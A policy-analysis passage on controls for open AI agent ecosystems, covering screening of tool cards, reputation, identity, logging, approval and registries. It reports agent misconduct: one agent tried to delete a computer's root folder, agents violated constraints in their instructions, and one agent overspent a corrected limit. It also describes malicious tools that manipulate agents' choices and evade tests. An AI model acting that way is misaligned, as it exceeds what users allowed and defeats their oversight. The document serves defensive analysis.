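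An operator that still wants to use an open ecosystem has two options. It can limit the agent to a few tools and a fixed procedure, which suits a customer-service desk but not a general-purpose assistant. Or it can keep a general-purpose agent and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The technical standards for identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Let's Encrypt filled a similar gap on the web by automatically issuing free certificates to websites. The framework identifies nobody with both the standing and the funding to do this for agents.

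The framework is based on published research and conversations with industry, not on tests of these controls. Evidence from elsewhere is uneven. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of open agent systems and related engineering. Attacks, benchmarks and defences accounted for 33 of them, and only two dealt mainly with operations. Revocation, which means withdrawing a tool or permission that an agent already has, was among the weakest areas. It matters because removing the cloned Paperclip skills from a marketplace in August did not remove the copies that users had installed.

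### Rules and guidance

Most of the official material specific to agents is guidance. The US standards agency NIST started a programme on AI agents in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), it covers identity, security and the ability of agents to work together. The law firm Pillsbury describes sessions at which NIST planned to hear from the finance, health care and education sectors. It also describes a separate NIST concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. These are early steps towards standards, and they impose no duties on anyone who publishes or runs an agent.

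OWASP, a software security non-profit, has published a list of ten AI agent risks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the first four as hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities or privileges, and compromised suppliers. Developers can use the list to decide what to test. But these four risks all concern security, so an agent could pass every test based on them and still send all its flight searches to whichever tool is listed first.

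Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Reid and colleagues draw on it for two measures. The first is to label each piece of data with its origin and keep the label through every handover, so that an investigator can find where a malicious instruction came in. The second is a joint map of the data that organisations intend to pass to one another, which each organisation can check against its legal duties. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have also published advice on adopting agents carefully.

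The European Union has binding law, though little of it was written with agents' choices in mind. The AI Act's heaviest duties depend on a system's purpose, such as hiring or assessing credit, so choosing a flight-search tool would probably fall outside them. Data-protection law is more relevant to over-sharing, because it requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for their purpose. The Digital Markets Act bars designated large platforms from ranking their own services above rivals' similar services, and its definition of ranking covers virtual assistants. It is less clear whether that definition also covers a single choice that the user never sees.

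A competition case about a search engine shows what a complaint about self-preference might involve. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own comparison-shopping service better placement in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Investigators could look at the results pages, but to show that an agent favours its owner's flight-search tool, investigators would need records of the shortlists the agent chose from, and perhaps an experiment that swapped the names of the tools' owners.

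### Screening against access

A stricter admission check is more likely to stop dangerous tools but also more likely to turn away honest providers. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured how often nine models accepted untrusted cards and rejected benign ones among the 310 agent cards from their web search. They counted the 27 suspicious cards and the one malicious card as untrusted, and the other 282 as benign. The table converts the published percentages for seven of the nine models into numbers of cards.

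| Judge | Untrusted cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 catches all 28 untrusted cards, three more than GPT-5.5, but wrongly flags 115 more benign ones. Part of this conflict comes from the choice of judge, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also catches all 28 and wrongly flags 49 fewer benign cards than Haiku.

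The remaining conflict worsens as the check gets stricter, because each extra card caught brings more false alarms. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5.5 adds six false alarms for each extra card caught. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Mistral Nemo adds 14 for each, and moving from Mistral Nemo to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite adds 38 for the last card. A registry for tools that handle payments might accept that last step, but a registry of weather tools probably shouldn't.

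I would not set a threshold from these figures alone.

There are only 28 untrusted cards, so each one changes a judge's catch rate by 3.6 percentage points. Of these, 27 merely have suspicious wording, so catching them all might protect nobody. Mistral Nemo does well here but caught only a third of the deliberately altered cards in the other test. False alarm rates are also unstable. Haiku flagged 45.7% of the 282 benign cards but only 15% of a random sample of 60 of them in the altered-card test. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two tests probably differed in some way. A registry would have to measure error rates on its own listings.

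False alarms matter more where bad listings are rarer. At the same error rates, in a registry of 10,000 cards with 100 untrusted, GPT-5.5 would catch about 89 of the untrusted cards and wrongly flag about 490 others, so about five out of six of its flags would be wrong. Haiku would flag more than 4,500 honest providers.

Registries can ease this conflict by restricting flagged tools instead of excluding them. For example, a flagged flight-search tool could still receive routes and dates, but not passport numbers, while a person reviews it. A registry could also tell providers which sentence caused the flag, so that honest ones can quickly remove unsupported claims, but the same explanation helps attackers revise a card until it passes. Any check that relies on the provider's own text will therefore involve some conflict, and only other evidence, such as tests of what the tool does, can reduce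 it further.

### Fair draws and malicious tools

Suppose five flight-search tools all do the job, but one of them also steals card details. An agent that picks a tool at random for each of 20 bookings has a 98.8% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of using the malicious tool at least once.

An agent that draws once and keeps the result uses the malicious tool with probability 20%. An average of four bookings go through that tool with either method, so the better method depends on the type of harm. If a single theft does all the damage, drawing again for each booking harms almost five times as many users. If the tool instead overcharges by €20 per booking, the average loss is €80 with either method, but with a single draw a fifth of users lose €400 and the rest lose nothing.

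If an agent always prefers one tool instead of choosing at random, all its users depend on that tool being honest, and an attacker can write a description designed to make its own tool the favourite. If the agent draws at random from five tools, one of them malicious, the malicious tool gets only a fifth of the calls, however attractive its description. The attacker's best response is to list copies of its tool, since five copies alongside the four honest tools would get 56% of the draws. Drawing among publishers instead of tools would prevent this, but only if the registry can tell that one publisher is behind all five copies.

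Checking tools for safety first and then drawing from those that pass removes most of the conflict. This is a stricter form of the filter-and-draw remedy for selection bias. If the check performed as well on tools as GPT-5.5 did on the public cards, the chance of drawing the malicious tool at least once in 20 draws would fall from 98.8% to about 11%. But the check would also have a nearly one in five chance of wrongly excluding at least one of the four honest tools. With Haiku's false-alarm rate, that chance would be 91%. The registry therefore also has to audit the check for fairness.

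An agent can also limit the data it sends at each step. It could pick freely from all five tools for the search, which needs only a route and dates, and book only through providers that have passed a stricter check. A malicious tool used only for the search could still return misleading fares, but it would not receive the passport number or card details.

### Reputation against newcomers

An agent that relies on track records will avoid a new tool, so the tool will never build a record. To be 95% confident that a tool fails in fewer than 1% of calls, an agent needs about 300 calls without a failure, because a tool that failed exactly 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance of completing 300 calls without a failure.

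If a registry reserves 1% of calls for a newcomer and there are 1,000 flight searches a day, the newcomer gets its 300 calls in a month. In a specialised field with 100 calls a day, it waits 300 days. Reserving 10% would shorten that wait to a month, but a user making 20 calls would then have an 88% chance of getting the unproven tool at least once, up from 18%.

Someone has to bear the risk of these first calls, so the conflict is partly inherent. A registry can take on some of the risk by making test calls itself. This would catch an incompetent tool without harming any user, although a deceptive one might detect the tests and behave well until they stop. A refundable deposit shifts the risk to the provider. At 5% interest, a €500 deposit costs an honest provider €25 a year, while one that the registry catches cheating loses all €500. Some hobbyists could not afford this, so a registry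 might ask for a smaller deposit for tools that handle no money or personal data.

A long record gives limited protection to set against these drawbacks. The cloned Paperclip skills built up installs for days before they turned malicious. Reid and colleagues add that reputation systems for agents must withstand Sybil attacks, in which one operator uses many identities to praise itself or escape a bad record. Otherwise, the systems cannot distinguish an honest newcomer from a cheat that has returned under a new name. They must also reward people for reporting bad experiences, because language models that summarise feedback tend to give praise too much weight. No deployed system did either when Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

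### Identity and logs against privacy

A large number of agents can belong to a much smaller number of people. According to security research that Reid and colleagues cite, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but the researchers could establish only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. If every agent could leave a review, a few people could outvote everyone else.

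Tying each agent to a verified person would make the count accurate. It would also let whoever holds the link see everything that person's agents do, and linking a user's tasks helped observers most in the experiments on tool calls. The conflict is milder if a registry treats those who offer services differently from those who search for them. A company that takes bookings from the public has a weak claim to anonymity, but the Lisbon traveller has no reason to identify themselves just to search the registry. The harder case is an individual who publishes a tool that a government or employer dislikes.

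Cryptography can separate some of these functions. A person could prove to a registry that they hold only one account there without giving a name, and use a different pseudonym at every registry. Each registry could then count one vote per person without being able to track that person across registries. However, registries also could not recognize someone whom another registry had banned for cheating. This part of the conflict is inherent, because no design can make the same person both traceable and untraceable across registries.

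Withdrawing an identity raises a similar problem. Reid and colleagues note that without a central provider in touch with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current systems therefore issue credentials that expire quickly. If a thief steals a credential at a random moment, a one-day credential remains usable for 12 hours on average, and a one-year credential for six months. But frequent renewal works badly for agents that run for months, and it gives the issuer a regular record of which agents are active.

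Logs are easier to limit. Suppose a flight-search tool overcharges in one of every 20 calls, and the registry keeps full details of a random tenth of all calls. Over 1,000 calls the tool overcharges 50 times, and the chance that the log misses all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The registry can therefore detect a tool that overcharges repeatedly while storing a tenth of the personal data. But a traveller whose passport number leaks once has only a 10% chance of finding that call in the log. To help that traveller, the agent and the provider could each keep a signed record of the call and reveal it only in a dispute. The signature would tie each party to its own record but wouldn't prove that the record is accurate.

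### A good match against minimal disclosure

An agent that tells every provider everything about the traveller may get better offers, but it also gives each one a profile of the traveller. The division of data suggested earlier for the Lisbon trip had seven items, counting the route and dates as one. Sending all seven to five flight-search tools makes 35 disclosures. If the agent instead sends only the route and dates to all five, and then sends the name, passport number, phone number and need for assistance to the one it books with, it makes nine disclosures.

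An agent can share less about the user without worsening the match if it does the filtering itself. For example, it can ask five companies for the accessibility details of every flight and compare them, rather than tell each company that the traveller uses a wheelchair. This works whenever providers publish the relevant facts. When a provider does need a fact about the user, it often needs less than the agent would send by default. A provider offering a discount to people over 65 needs to know only whether the user is over 65, but a birth date would reveal which of some 33,000 days the user was born on. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that disclose only the needed fact, such as one that confirms a buyer has sufficient funds without revealing the balance. They also suggest that the agent work only with placeholders, while separate software inserts the real values that each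 recipient is allowed to see.

Some services can't avoid the conflict. An insurer that prices by age and health must know both to make an offer, so comparing five insurers means disclosing these details to five companies. A broker could collect the quotes without passing on a name, but it would then hold the profile. Negotiation also leaks information, because agents often disclose private facts while explaining a decision, and the other side can learn from what an agent refuses or concedes. The framework therefore treats checks on individual messages as only a partial solution. Data-minimising tools that inspect one call at a time have the same weakness.

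### Limits, approval and usefulness

Restricting an agent is the most dependable control in an open environment, but it also makes the agent less useful. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM and found that the developers' main protections often reduced the autonomy and flexibility that made the products useful. The developers also lacked reliable ways to tell whether the protections worked. They gave priority to risks that threatened the product or the business and tended to consider users' privacy later. All 35 work for one company, so developers elsewhere may set different priorities.

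Some restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness more than others. One developer's agent had tried to find and delete a computer's root folder, and blocking that takes nothing useful away from the user. Blocking every unknown website, however, would stop the same agent from finding a cheaper flight. How a restriction is enforced also matters. Developers often wrote their rules into the agent's instructions, and one complained that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints" because the agent could violate them. A spending cap built into the payment software applies even if the agent ignores its instructions.

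Human approval uses up the user's attention. If an agent makes 50 tool calls a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, the user spends about 17 minutes a day on approvals and will probably stop checking properly. If the agent asks only about the 5% of calls that spend money or release sensitive data, approvals take less than a minute a day.

Approval can also fail because of timing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent has checked its limit only at the start of several days of negotiation, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this. The framework also suggests a period in which either side can cancel, which works better for server hardware than for the last seat at a low fare.

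### Open registries and curated stores

An open registry lets a student who builds a better flight search tool reach users without permission from a company that may sell a rival product. Its public listings also let outsiders audit it, as Koi and Antiy CERT did with ClawHub, whereas researchers studying a closed store depend on its owner for data.

Attackers exploited the same openness. In *ASTELD*, Li and colleagues argue that the choices that made OpenClaw accessible to people without technical training, including a marketplace where anyone could publish, also created its most serious weaknesses. In its early months, OpenClaw required no code review for new skills and had no security response team. *ASTELD* also compares eight agent platforms and finds none that combines running on the user's own machine with security fit for a large company. Eight platforms are too few to show that the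 combination is impossible, and ClawHub's later scanning shows that a registry can add checks and stay open.

A curated store has somebody who can refuse a tool, remove it and answer complaints, which takes money. At half an hour per skill, reviewing the 67,453 skills on ClawHub in May 2026 once would take about 20 people a full year. Reviewing the 1.6 million on SkillsMP would take about 470. Updates would need further review, and publishing is getting easier. According to UK research that Reid and colleagues cite, the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A store could therefore afford careful human review only if it stayed small or had a wealthy owner.

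That owner would gain a great deal of power, because it could decide who may sell, charge for admission, and list its own flight-search tool first. If it also built the model that chooses among the tools, a rejected or neglected provider would have few ways to show which part of the system was responsible. One wrong approval also reaches every agent that relies on the store. The tampered Claude Code extension stayed in Cursor's own marketplace for about 11 hours.

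Open registries have powerful parties too, though they are harder to see. When thousands of tools are similar, whoever runs the search and ranks the results determines much of what agents pick, and so do the companies that make the agents' models. Providers that can afford to test and polish their descriptions also gain an advantage. If most agents avoid any tool that a popular scanner flags, the scanner's maker in effect controls which tools get into the registry, even if the registry claims to admit everyone.

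A registry could separate listing from approval. Anyone could publish, several independent reviewers would assess the tools, and each user or company would decide whose approval its agents require. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly rejects 10% of honest tools and wrongly approves 10% of malicious ones. If an agent accepts any tool that at least two of them approve, both error rates fall to 2.8%, which improves both security and access. This assumes the reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers that use the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so the error rates could stay close to 10%. Most users would also never change the reviewers that came with their agent, which would leave much of a store owner's power with whoever chose the default.
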